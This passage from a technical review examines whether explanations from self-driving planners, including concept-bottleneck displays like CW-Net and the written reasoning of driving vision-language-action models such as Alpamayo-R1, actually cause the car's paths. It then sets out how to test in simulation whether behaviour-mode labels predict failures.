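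To find out whether the cone could also stop the car by itself, the researchers would have to put it on another part of the track. Tomov attributes the phantom to the planner's past training data, but something at that spot must have triggered it, perhaps a kerb or a shadow. The display showed the internal state that accompanied the stop, but not the cue in the scene. To find the cue, the researchers would have had to keep changing the scene until the phantom disappeared.

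The classifier's mean precision in the preprint is 23%, so it would also be expected to report a stopped vehicle falsely fairly often. In the fully wrapped planner, such a false report causes the stop because the reward layer acts on it. The original planner may stop for a different reason, so an engineer who wants to repair it should first check that it stops at that spot without the wrapper.

In the third test, the car stopped each time it approached a cyclist. Later analysis found that a separate emergency braking system had stopped it, and that the planner had been choosing paths that would have hit the cyclist. The value for "close to cyclist" had been low. Because the car stopped, the safety driver had reasonably believed that the planner had taken the cyclist into account.

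The published accounts differ slightly on what went wrong. MIT News says the model "wasn't properly configured to detect the cyclist". Tomov says the vehicle did detect the cyclist, but that the experimental planner didn't use that detection in its decisions. The Rundown reconciles the two by reporting that the perception system detected the cyclist, but that nobody had set up the planner to receive cyclists as an input.

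If that is right, the "close to cyclist" unit could never have worked properly in that planner. A classifier can't detect a cyclist from an internal description that contains no information about cyclists, so at best it could learn things that tend to accompany them, such as a cycle lane or a low speed. The low value was a correct warning in this test. But on a street with a cycle lane, the same unit might have given a high value for a cyclist the planner had no information about, and the driver would have been falsely reassured. Before trusting any concept on the list, an engineer should confirm that the planner receives the input it depends on, then check the unit's recall for that concept alone, because an average over all the concepts can hide a unit that never works.

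Kenny and colleagues left out a fourth case because the car's braking came from the trajectory generator, which supplies the candidate paths, and not from the concept. If every candidate slows down, the planner will choose a path that slows down whatever the concepts are. Leaving the case out was fair, since it didn't illustrate the method, but a count of how often the generator caused the braking would have been useful, because a driver watching the display can't tell when this happens.

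### Whether the display helps people

The preprint includes a study with 120 participants that measured how strongly people agreed with wrong beliefs about the car's behaviour, such as that it was stopping for the cone. Average agreement was much lower with CW-Net's explanations (3.37) than without them (5.46). This matters on the road because such beliefs can lead people to trust a planner for the wrong reason.

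The study can't show whether the explanations are selective. It tested only situations where the obvious belief is wrong. In those situations, any explanation that contradicts the obvious belief will improve people's answers, even if the system would contradict the obvious belief in every situation. A classifier with many false alarms might produce such explanations. The study also needed to test ordinary situations, in which the car really does stop for the cone. If agreement with the correct belief fell there by as much as it rose in the tested situations, the display would only be making people doubtful.

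The *Nature* version partly addresses this. According to The Rundown, one online study had nine Motional experts and 30 people without expertise. Another compared concept explanations with information about the car's speed and steering, using data from the 99 participants who remained after attention checks. People predicted the car's behaviour better with the concepts, including during surprising events.

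The comparison with speed and steering is a good control because people can infer a lot from speed alone about whether a car is about to stop. Comparing explanations with a blank screen would therefore overstate how much the concepts help. Wang and colleagues' study of neuron rules had no such baseline.

A person was driving the car when Motional made the recordings on public roads in Las Vegas. The planner was computing its concepts and paths but wasn't in control. The study therefore measures whether people can anticipate the car in short clips, not whether a safety driver watching the road would read the display in time to take over. In the cyclist test on the track, the safety driver became more careful around the cyclist after noticing the low value, which is encouraging, but this is one driver in one situation. According to The Rundown, nobody has established whether the system reduces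 crashes.

Better prediction isn't proof of faithfulness either, as Jacovi and Goldberg's example of random highlights shows.

### What causal faithfulness covers

Kenny told MIT News that CW-Net is "causally faithful in how it makes decisions", and that this provides "certain guarantees". Tomov made a stronger claim, saying, "If the car brakes, it's because a given concept triggered it". He contrasted this with explanations in ordinary sentences, which are understandable but may be inaccurate.

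In the fully wrapped planner, the reward layer receives only the concept values, so it can score two paths differently only if those values differ. Few other explanations of driving policies offer a guarantee like this, and saliency maps and probes do not.

Tomov's claim is too strong, though. In his own example, the backup system made the car brake for the cyclist while the relevant concept had a low value. The guarantee covers only the planner's choice among the candidates that the trajectory generator gives it, and emergency braking can override that choice.

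Even inside the planner, a high value doesn't show that a concept decided anything. Suppose the reward layer multiplies each concept value by a fixed weight and adds up the results. These invented numbers describe two candidate paths on the street with the van:

| Concept | Weight | Value if the car carries on | Value if it stops | Contribution to choosing the stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching stopped vehicle | −4 | 0.8 | 0.3 | +2.0 |
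| Close to cyclist | −6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Making progress | +2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −1.6 |
| Total score | | −5.6 | −5.2 | +0.4 |

The car stops because −5.2 is higher than −5.6. The stopped vehicle outweighs the lost progress, while the cyclist affects both paths equally and so has no effect on the choice. A display of the chosen path's values would still draw attention to the cyclist, because "close to cyclist" has the highest value on that path. A more useful display would show how much each concept contributes to the chosen path's lead over the best alternative. With a more complicated reward layer, an engineer can get a similar figure by replacing the chosen path's value for one concept at a time with the other path's value and measuring how much the lead changes.

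Leakage also limits the guarantee. The wiring ensures that a unit's value affected the score, but it can't ensure that the value represents the concept the unit is named after. If "approaching stopped vehicle" also encodes red lights, the unit can cause a stop when there is no stopped vehicle, and drivers and engineers will naturally think the planner stopped for one. The simplest check is to gather scenes with no stopped vehicle and see whether the unit's value still helps to predict a red light. A stronger check is to override the unit. At the cone, for example, the engineer could hold it at zero for every candidate path and see whether the planner now chooses to drive on. Neither MIT News nor Tomov mentions such a test.

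A unit can also be faithful to the planner but wrong about the road, as with the phantom vehicle. This helps engineers, because it exposes the mistake the planner is acting on, but a passenger may take the same words as a description of the street. The display could instead say "planner is treating this as a stopped vehicle", which is clumsier than "approaching stopped vehicle" but harder to misread.

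The researchers acknowledge several of these limits. On their project page, according to The Rundown, they call CW-Net a proof of concept tested in limited scenarios with one type of planner. They also say there that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities and that a production display would have to avoid distracting them. MIT News reports that they may extend CW-Net to more concepts and try other training methods. With a longer list of concepts, more of the planner's decision would pass through correctly named concepts, which should make leakage less likely, but the driver would also have more to read while the car is moving.

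The screen that shows the concepts could also show when the emergency system overrides the planner. This would be simple to add, because the car's computer already records the overrides, and it wouldn't depend on better concepts. The safety driver in the cyclist test could then have seen at the first stop that the planner hadn't stopped the car.

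## Asking a driving model to explain itself in words

An explanation in words can describe any cause for a stop, such as a child about to step out from behind a parked van, including causes missing from a fixed list of named concepts. But a driving model can usually choose its action without using the explanation, whereas a planner with a concept bottleneck has to make its decision through its named units.

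Engineers can get written explanations from a driving system by training a captioner on human-written examples, connecting a captioner to the planner's internal activations, or using a vision-language-action model (VLA) that writes its reasoning before it plans.

### A captioner trained on onlookers' explanations

The first approach goes back to *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim et al., 2018), which distinguished rationalisations, which justify the car's behaviour after the fact, from introspective explanations, which draw on the system's internal state. The paper also introduced BDD-X, a dataset that adds written explanations to dashboard-camera videos. According to *X-Blocks* (2026), the videos last about 40 seconds and show human driving, and each explanation describes an action and gives a justification for it.

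Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these explanations are often rationalisations themselves, because an observer wrote them rather than the driver. A captioner trained on them learns what an onlooker would write about a stop. On the street with the parked van, it would probably write that the van is blocking the lane, even if the policy stopped because it mistook the green light for a red one.

To make the text more introspective, they tied the captioner's attention to the controller's. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) describes two versions. With strong alignment, the captioner uses the controller's attention map. With weak alignment it has its own map, and training penalises the difference between the two:

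$$D(\alpha\,\|\,\beta)=\sum_i\alpha_i\log\frac{\alpha_i}{\beta_i}$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the controller's weight on image region $i$ and $\beta_i$ is the captioner's. Suppose the controller puts 0.9 of its weight on the van and 0.1 on the traffic light. The penalty is 0.04 for a captioner with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and 1.76 for one with weights of 0.1 and 0.9.

The penalty makes the captioner attend to the same regions as the controller, but it doesn't constrain what the captioner writes about them. The controller's attention map is also an uncertain guide to its decision, since Kim and Canny found that most of the attended regions they masked had no measurable effect on steering. Kim and colleagues report that alignment generally improved the explanations, but they measured this by how well the text matched the human rationalisations, so the improvement is in plausibility.

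### A captioner connected to the planner

*Hint-AD* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls text "declarative" if it justifies the driving without using anything the driving model computed. It proposes "aligned" text instead, for which the captioner also receives the intermediate outputs of the model's perception, prediction and planning. If perception has missed a van, this captioner may be less likely to mention it, even if the van is plainly visible in the camera image.

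The planner still doesn't use the sentence to produce its path, so the captioner is a probe, like the parallel variant of CW-Net but with a larger vocabulary. Like any probe, it may report information that the planner didn't use. One could test for this by changing an intermediate output, such as by removing the van from the list of detected objects, and checking whether the path and the sentence change together.

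### Following an instruction

In a VLA, text can affect the path. *SimLingo* (2025) presents a camera-only VLA for CARLA that drives, answers questions about the scene and follows instructions. The paper argues that answering questions is useful for driving only if the answers fit the actions, so it adds a task called Action Dreaming, in which the model has to produce the actions that match an instruction. On the street with the van, the instruction could be to wait behind the van or to pull out round it. If the path changes when only the instruction is changed, then the instruction caused the difference.

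This shows that words can affect the path, but not that the model's own reasons do. An instruction gives the planner information that isn't in the images, so the planner has to use it. The model's own reasons contain only what the model worked out from its inputs, which the planner can use directly. *Language2Drive* (2026) studies whether driving VLAs follow instructions, and *VLADriveBench* (2026) studies how their reasoning relates to their actions.

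### How Alpamayo-R1 learned to give reasons

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes the most detailed attempt to make a driving model's stated reasons affect how it drives. The model takes in camera images and two seconds of the car's motion, writes a short explanation, and then generates a six-second path.

NVIDIA's researchers found three faults in earlier collections of driving explanations. Some explanations were too vague to identify a manoeuvre, such as advice to be cautious. Some cited irrelevant details, such as sunny weather. Others cited events that happened after the decision, because the annotators had seen the whole video.

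They designed their own labels, called the Chain of Causation, to prevent this. They chose clips that contain a clear decision and marked a keyframe, usually half a second before the car's behaviour changes. An annotator first watches only the two seconds before the keyframe and lists anything that might affect the decision. The annotator then watches the next six seconds and chooses at most one of seven decisions about speed and one of eight about lateral movement. The final sentence must link these decisions to causes from the list. A second annotator checks it, and auditors review 10–20% of the human labels.

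People verified only about a tenth of the dataset's 700,000 video segments, and large models such as GPT-5 labelled the rest by a similar procedure. GPT-5 also graded a sample of 2,000, and its grades agreed with human grades 92% of the time. In GPT-5's grading, the structured labels scored 132.8% higher for cause and effect than free-form explanations.

The labels are still annotators' explanations of another person's driving. When a car is waiting in a queue at a red light, the labelling rules say annotators should name the stopped car ahead as the cause, not the light. This keeps the labels consistent, but it is a convention about wording. A model trained on these labels will tend to write "stopped vehicle ahead" in a queue even if its path depends on the light.

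### Rewarding agreement between words and path

After the model was trained on these labels, its explanations often did not match its paths. At one stop sign, its text described the car stopping and then accelerating, but its path stopped halfway and never continued. NVIDIA's researchers tried to correct this with reinforcement learning. The model produces several explanations and paths for the same scene, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

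The reward has three parts. A large reasoning model grades the explanation from 0 to 5 against the label. A second term penalises collisions, jerky motion and distance from the human path. The third part is the consistency reward:

$$r_{con}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } m(z)\text{ matches }m(\tau)\text{ in both speed and direction}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $z$ is the text, $\tau$ the path, and $m$ the manoeuvre that a set of simple rules extracts from each. The table shows the results for a small version of the model with 0.5 billion parameters:

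| Training | Path error | Reasoning grade | Consistency | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| + reasoning reward | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| + reasoning and consistency | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| + reasoning, consistency and safety | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

The second row shows the risk of judging explanations by reading them. When training rewarded only the explanation, its grade rose by almost half, but its agreement with the path fell. Adding the consistency reward more than reversed that fall. However, this reward compares only the manoeuvres, so "slowing for the van" and "slowing for the light" receive the same consistency reward if the car slows down.

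Learning to write reasons also improved the driving, at least in open-loop tests. On a set of difficult scenes, the best of the model's six predictions had an error of 0.994 metres when it was trained only on paths, 0.928 metres when it also wrote a short description of the manoeuvre, and 0.868 metres when it was trained on full explanations. Naming the manoeuvre therefore accounts for about half of the gain.

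The closed-loop evidence is weaker. In 75 simulated scenarios, the share in which the car left the road fell from 17% to 11%, with error margins of 2–3 points. The 25% reduction in close encounters that NVIDIA's researchers report was a fall from 4% to 3%, or less than one scenario in 75. The distance driven between events that were the car's fault hardly changed.

None of these gains shows that the text affects the path after training. Learning to write explanations may instead improve the model's internal representation of the scene, which the path generator also uses. Whether the text affects the path matters in practice because writing the explanation takes 70 of the model's 99 milliseconds of computing time.

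### Why agreement doesn't show that the words caused the path

A VLA of this kind produces text $z$ and a path $a$ from an input $o$ with probability

$$\pi(z,a\mid o)=\pi(z\mid o)\,\pi(a\mid z,o)$$

The second factor contains $o$ as well as $z$, so the path generator receives the images and the car's motion along with the text. It could learn to ignore the text, and the path would still usually match the text because both are based on the same scene.

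Suppose a model chooses only between stopping and going, and its text and path each match the human driver's decision 90% of the time. Even if their errors are independent, the text and path are both right in 81% of scenes and both wrong in 1%, so they agree in 82%. The training data encourages this agreement because each label describes the manoeuvre in the recorded path.

A consistency reward also doesn't ensure that the text guides the path. If the model writes "stop" but its path carries on, it can earn the reward by changing either one to match the other. The other rewards will favour one of these changes, but the consistency reward is the same for both.

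*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) makes the argument formally. It describes a faithful model as a chain in which the scene determines a description, the description determines a justification, the justification determines a manoeuvre, and the manoeuvre determines the path. Each link must then be consistent with the one before it. But consistency does not prove that a model is faithful, because the model can produce consistent text and compute its path some other way.

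They also report that the share of outputs that were consistent throughout rose from 27.7% to 43.4% when they trained a planner purely to reduce its path error, even though the reward didn't include any measure of agreement.

Their definition is too strict for a real planner, though. The phrase "stop behind the van" doesn't give the distance to the van, so a path generator that received only that phrase couldn't stop in the right place. A more realistic requirement is that the text determines the manoeuvre and the images determine its exact shape.

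### Taking away the images or the reasoning

If a model gives the same answers without its camera images, the answers can't come from them. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, built the benchmark DriveBench to test for this. It has 19,200 frames and 20,498 question–answer pairs, and its 17 settings cover clean images, corrupted images and text alone.

*Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts* (2025) summarises DriveBench's main finding that models often gave plausible answers without using the images. For one set of questions about the car's behaviour, "going straight" was the right answer about 78.6% of the time, so a model could score well without any image. DriveBench tests only a model's answers, not its driving path, so a model that fails the test could still use the images to drive.

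Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, tested the path. They built a dataset of about 50,000 nuPlan scenes with explanations by GPT-4.1, and trained several versions of the same model on different parts of it. They then scored each version on up to 2,800 test scenes:

| Version | Images | Writes reasoning | Motion and route | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
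| Full model | Yes | Yes | Yes | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| No reasoning | Yes | No | Yes | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| No reasoning or images | No | No | Yes | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| No past positions | Yes | Yes | Partly | 82.82 | 87.93 |
| No motion or route | Yes | Yes | No | 54.56 | 79.19 |

The version with neither images nor reasoning drove as well as the full model. This is an extreme case of the shortcut in which a model plans from the car's own speed and past motion. Song and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is a by-product of training and not a cause of the plan.

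They also replaced the decision stated in the trained full model's reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene, then let the model go on to generate the path. The open-loop score fell only from 92.56 to 92.39. In another test, they mirrored the car's past sideways movement but left the images unchanged. In every case they inspected, the text still described the correct turn, but the path went the other way.

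This is strong evidence about these models on this dataset but weaker evidence about driving VLAs in general, because the scenes were evidently so easy that a model could drive through them without the images. Reasoning can't add much in such scenes. The effect of replacing the decision is also uncertain, since Song and colleagues report the driving score but not how far the paths moved. Large changes in a few scenes could disappear in an average over thousands.

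### Changing the words and measuring the path

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) directly measured how much the path moved when a model's written reasoning changed. They tested four published VLAs: AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and its successor Alpamayo-1.5. Each model first wrote its own reasoning. The researchers then edited the text, kept the images, motion and random seed the same, and had the model generate a new path.

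They used five edits:

- delete the reasoning
- replace it with meaningless filler of the same length
- swap the stated decision for one from another scene
- have a language model rewrite it as a different decision
- negate it with a fixed template

A model may also react to new wording with the same meaning. They therefore made a paraphrase of each text and subtracted its effect:

$$\Delta_T=d(a_T,a_{own})-d(a_{para},a_{own})$$

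where $a_{own}$ is the path from the model's own text, $a_T$ the path after edit $T$, $a_{para}$ the path after the paraphrase, and $d$ the average distance between two paths. The last column of the table gives the movement when they blanked the cameras, for scale. All values are in metres.

| Model and dataset | Deleted | Filler | Swapped | Rewritten | Negated | Cameras blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
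| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

The paths planned by AutoVLA and ORION changed most when the text was missing or meaningless, and much less when it stated a different decision. These models seem to need some text in that position, but its content has little effect on the path. For Alpamayo-1.5, by contrast, deleting the reasoning changed the path no more than a paraphrase did, while all three changes of decision moved it by about half a metre or more. It can apparently plan from the images without text, but contradictory text can still change the path.

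According to Manalu and colleagues, the only difference between the two Alpamayo models is that the newer one was also trained with reinforcement learning. The Alpamayo-R1 they tested had been trained on labels alone, so their results for it don't contradict the gains in NVIDIA's paper. The comparison gives NVIDIA's approach some support, because negating the decision had about six times as large an effect after reinforcement learning. This suggests that the training did more than make the words match the path.

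Manalu and colleagues call the link between words and path weak, partly because changing the stated decision had at most 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras, a maximum reached in Alpamayo-1.5. That comparison may be unfair, because a blank image can change the speed and the whole route of the path, whereas changing "nudge left" to "nudge right" should move it by only a metre or so. Measuring how far the path moved towards the new decision would be more informative, since the average distance would also count a path that moved the wrong way.

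When AutoVLA's unedited text specified left or right, its path ended on that side in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes. Alpamayo-1.5's path matched its text in only 71 of 155 scenes, no better than chance. AutoVLA's text therefore usually agrees with its path, even though the content of the text has little effect on the path. Alpamayo-1.5's text has more effect on its path but often seems to disagree with it.

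The result for Alpamayo-1.5 may exaggerate the disagreement. AutoVLA's left and right paths were typically about 7 metres apart, which suggests that most were turns at junctions, but Alpamayo's text often describes small nudges within a lane. If the road bends left, a car that nudges right to pass a truck will still end up to the left of where it started, and this test would count that as a contradiction. Measuring the path from the centre of the lane would avoid this.

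In a last test, Manalu and colleagues removed from the images the object that the model's text had given as the reason, in 425 cases across AutoVLA and the two Alpamayo models. The new text consistently stopped mentioning the object, which is good evidence that the text depends on the images. The new path didn't always follow the new text, but they don't report how often it didn't.

Making a car follow its text more closely isn't clearly an improvement. If the text wrongly says the crossing is clear and the cameras show a pedestrian, the car should stop. A direct route from the images to the path makes the car safer when the text is wrong, but makes the text less reliable as an explanation. Engineers who want both safety and reliable explanations could have the car slow down and record a fault whenever the text and images disagree.

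### Training for faithful reasons

NVIDIA acknowledges in its paper that training on labels alone can leave the model's words inconsistent with its path, and proposes the consistency reward to fix this. Foutter and colleagues, who include a researcher at NVIDIA, think the reward doesn't go far enough. They had an annotator compare Alpamayo's reasoning before and after reinforcement learning in 200 scenes. The paths often improved even where the reasoning was no better or had got worse.

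They then trained a critic called Pinocchio to check five links between the scene, the parts of the explanation and the path, and used its output as a reward for their own planner. The table compares this reward with others on about 20,000 scenes from Germany. A scene counts as consistent only if all five links are consistent.

| Reward added to training on labels | Path error | Consistent throughout |
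|---|---|---|
| None | 6.12 m | 27.7% |
| Path error only | 4.17 m | 43.4% |
| Language model compares the reasoning with the expert's | 4.28 m | 57.5% |
| Test with swapped reasoning | 4.20 m | 43.9% |
| Pinocchio | 4.32 m | 61.4% |

Pinocchio produced the most consistent explanations, with slightly higher path error. However, Google's Gemini model graded the results, and Pinocchio had learned from Gemini's labels, so its planner had an advantage. The reward in the fourth row is based on changing the reasoning, which is closer to testing whether the reasoning influences the driving. Yet it produced almost the same consistency as rewarding path error only (43.9% against 43.4%), as one would expect if consistency and influence are separate.

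Foutter and colleagues also added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 images. Their planner's words and path were both appropriate in 7.6% of cases, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. The 1.6-fold improvement they report is the difference between about five scenes and three. They emphasise that all the scores are low and that they did not test how the planner would drive on after its own mistakes.

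### A check for a stated reason

An engineer can combine these tests to check a VLA's explanation for a mode. Suppose that a car stops on the street with the parked van and its text reads, "Stop because a van is blocking the lane." The engineer keeps the images, past motion, route and random seed the same and generates a path for each of these versions:

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Own text | Stop because a van is blocking the lane. |
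| Paraphrase | Come to a halt, as there is a van in the way. |
| Deleted | (nothing) |
| Filler | Dots of the same length |
| Replaced | Keep a steady speed to follow the car ahead. |
| Contradicted | The lane is clear, so carry on. |

For a stop, the distance covered in four seconds is a better measure than the average distance between paths, because it shows whether the car moved towards the new decision. The engineer also needs a realistic value for "carrying on". One way to get it is to edit the van out of the images, let the model write new text, and measure how far it then plans to drive. The influence of the stated decision is

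$$\phi=\frac{p_{con}-p_{para}}{p_{free}-p_{para}}$$

where $p_{con}$ is the distance with the contradicted text, $p_{para}$ the distance with the paraphrase and $p_{free}$ the distance without the van. If these are 9, 6 and 24 metres, $\phi$ is 3/18, or about 17%. A value near 1 means that the text can determine the manoeuvre by itself, and a value near 0 means that it has almost no influence. If $p_{free}$ is about the same as $p_{para}$, removing the van didn't release the car, so the formula doesn't apply and the explanation is already in doubt.

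The pattern across the versions matters more than any single number:

| What happens to the path | What it means |
|---|---|
| No version moves it more than the paraphrase does | The text is a caption, and the path comes from the other inputs |
| Deletion and filler move it, but replacement and contradiction don't | The model needs some text there, but the meaning has little effect |
| Replacement and contradiction move it towards the new decision, but deletion doesn't | The text can change the decision, but the model would have stopped without it |
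| Deletion, replacement and contradiction all make the car carry on | The stated decision is helping to cause the stop |
| It moves, but not towards the new decision | The edit has disturbed the model, so the test shows nothing about the meaning |

These edits change the decision, "stop", so even the fourth result can show only that the stated decision affects the path. It doesn't show that the van is the reason for the decision. To test the stated reason, the engineer can change it and keep the decision, for example by writing "Stop because of the stop line." If the car then plans to stop at the line instead of behind the van, the stated reason also affects the path.

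The engineer should then look again at the version with the van edited out. If the new text no longer mentions the van and the car drives on, the original explanation has passed its strictest test. If the text no longer mentions the van but the car still stops in the same place, the van wasn't necessary for the stop, and the original explanation was at best incomplete. If the car drives on but the text still gives a van as the reason for its behaviour, the van affected the path, but the text doesn't depend on what the cameras show.

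## Testing whether mode labels predict failures in simulation

A mode label can describe a policy's behaviour correctly without helping to predict failures. If a car spends a third of its time waiting behind other vehicles and nearly always does so safely, knowing that it is in that mode hardly helps an engineer predict the next crash. Simulation is the practical place to test which labels predict failures, because the car can crash as often as necessary and an engineer can rerun any crash.

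The test has five steps:

1. Write down what counts as a failure, and when a failure begins, before looking at any labels.
2. Generate enough failures to count.
3. Record which mode was on in a fixed window, such as three seconds, before each failure began.
4. Compare the failures with successful runs in similar situations, using a window of the same length.
5. Freeze the detector and repeat the comparison on new scenarios, then on another version of the policy.

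### Deciding what counts as a failure

Failure is defined before anyone looks at the labels, because someone who has seen a label turn on just before a harmless swerve will be tempted to count the swerve as a near miss.

A benchmark score is a poor substitute for a definition of failure. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) blocked a corridor in CARLA with two parked cars, so the right decision was to stop. One agent drove through anyway, touching the cars, and averaged a driving score of 52.2, while the agents that stopped averaged between 37.8 and 40.6. Treating the lowest-scoring runs as failures would have counted the safe stops as failures and the collisions as successes. Bench2Drive's comfort score has a similar fault, as *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) found that it mostly measures how long the car stands still, with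 a correlation of 0.97 across eight models.

A list of events is safer. *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Liang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) counts collisions, red-light and stop-sign violations, and departures from the route. This list leaves out a car that waits forever behind a parked van. The simulator may end such a run because the car is blocked, but being blocked isn't one of the paper's prediction targets. To count needless stops, an engineer has to add a rule, such as ten seconds at a standstill with a clear way past.

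Each failure also needs a start time. For robot arms, *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) uses whichever comes first, the last time the robot drops the object or the time by which a fixed share of successful attempts had reached the stage that the failed one never reaches. The second rule can also be used for driving. If 95% of successful runs are past the van within 12 seconds, a run that is still waiting after 12 seconds is counted as failing from that point.

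### Finding enough failures

The simplest source is a fixed benchmark. Every policy faces the same routes, so comparisons are fair, but a good policy may fail too rarely to count its failures by mode. Bulat and colleagues get more from each scenario by varying one measured factor at a time, such as the width of a corridor or the time gap in oncoming traffic. They use measurements to determine whether the car should go or stop in each variant. An engineer can then compare a failure with a success that differs only in the value of one factor.

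Other methods search for failures by varying disturbances, such as the behaviour of other drivers, the movements of pedestrians and the noise in the sensors. Falsification looks for any sequence of disturbances that makes the car fail, so it may return a very unlikely one, like five drivers all braking at random in the same second. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. It trains a second policy by reinforcement learning to choose disturbances that make the car fail but are as probable as possible.

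Either search returns single examples, which can be long lists of numbers that nobody can interpret. Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles*, search for a description that covers many failures. They write the description in signal temporal logic, which adds two operators to ordinary "and", "or" and "not": $\Box$ means "always" and $\Diamond$ means "eventually", each over a stated period. For example,

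$$\Box_{[0,\,0.36]}\;a_{maj}$$

means that another car accelerates hard throughout the first 0.36 seconds. The aim is to find the formula $\varphi$ that solves

$$\max_{\varphi}\;\mathbb E_{x\sim p(x\mid x\in\varphi)}\big[p(x)\big]\quad\text{subject to } x\in E$$

where $x$ is a sequence of disturbances, $p(x)$ its probability and $E$ the set of sequences that end in a failure. In practice the search starts with 1,000 random formulas. For each one, it generates disturbances that satisfy the formula, runs the simulation and scores the formula by how probable the resulting failures are. It then keeps, alters and recombines the better formulas for 30 generations.

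The table compares some of the formulas with importance sampling, which simply makes unusual disturbances more common:

| Scenario | What the formula requires | Failures with the formula | Failures with importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn, oncoming car slow | The oncoming car accelerates hard at the start | 96.8% | 0.8% |
| Left turn, oncoming car fast | The oncoming car signals a turn or brakes hard at the start | 16.4% | 0.18% |
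| Crossing, small sensor errors | The pedestrian keeps to one slight acceleration | 100% | 13% |
| Crossing, large sensor errors | The pedestrian accelerates steadily, with a constant error in the measured speed | 100% | 8% |

The left-turn formulas are easy to understand. The car relies on a turn signal, or doesn't account for a sudden burst of speed. The first crossing formula is less helpful, since pedestrians ordinarily barely change speed, and it doesn't explain why the car failed to stop.

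Corso and Kochenderfer tested a car that follows hand-written rules, so their results don't show how learned policies fail. The method would also work on a learned policy, though, because it uses only the outcome of each run. More recently, *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) uses language models to draft the formulas.

The formula with a 16.4% failure rate is more useful for testing labels than those with a 100% rate, which leave no successes to compare with the failures. The 16.4% formula produces both under the same description, so an engineer can check whether the mode differed between them.

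### Counting failures with and without the mode

Suppose an engineer runs a policy 1,000 times and 60 runs fail. A "waiting behind a vehicle" mode is on in the window before the critical moment in 100 runs, and 24 of these fail. The label's precision is 24%, and its recall is 24 out of 60, or 40%. Of the 900 runs without the mode, 36 fail, which is 4%. The mode seems to make a failure six times as likely.

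However, the car waits behind vehicles mostly in dense traffic, where it also has more chances to hit something. The engineer should split the runs by traffic:

| Traffic | Mode | Runs | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | On | 80 | 20 | 25.0% |
| Dense | Off | 120 | 20 | 16.7% |
| Light | On | 20 | 4 | 20.0% |
| Light | Off | 780 | 16 | 2.1% |

To see how much of the link was due to traffic density, the engineer works out how many of the 100 runs with the mode on would have failed at the rates for runs without it in the same traffic:

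$$80\times\frac{20}{120}+20\times\frac{16}{780}\approx 13.7$$

The overall 4% failure rate predicts 4 of the 24 failures, leaving 20 to explain. Traffic density accounts for 9.7 of those, about half. The other 10.3 remain linked to the mode, whose failure rate is six times the overall rate but 1.7 times the rate predicted from traffic density.

The remaining link isn't the same in both kinds of traffic. In dense traffic the difference is 8.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from roughly −3 to +20, so the label may add nothing there. In light traffic the failure rate is almost ten times higher with the mode on, but this rests on four failures. For such a small cell, the Wilson interval is a reasonable choice:

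$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $\hat p=0.2$, $n=20$ and $z=1.96$, the interval is 8% to 42%. The interval for light traffic without the mode is 1.3% to 3.3%, so the two don't overlap. The mode is very probably a warning sign in light traffic, but 20 runs are too few to tell whether the failure rate with it is closer to one in twelve or two in five. The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. If the 20 runs came from three routes, the true uncertainty would be larger.

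The engineer should also check whether a simpler alarm would do. One that goes off whenever traffic is dense would have a precision of 20% (40 failures in 200 runs) and a recall of 67%. It would be nearly as precise as the mode label, catch far more failures, and require no access to the network.

Density has to be measured before the mode comes on. If the car's waiting causes a queue behind it, the queue is a result of the mode, and splitting the runs by a density that includes the queue would hide part of the mode's effect.

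The same difficulty arises in a real study, *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (Rogers, Lin and Brown, 2026), which looked for features in a robot-arm VLA that accompany failure. Of the 30 attempts in which feature 480 was most active, 29 failed. But the feature was also strongly active in failed attempts to put two moka pots on a stove, a task that the robot fails 88% of the time anyway. Comparing attempts within each task would show how much the feature helps predict failure once the task is known.

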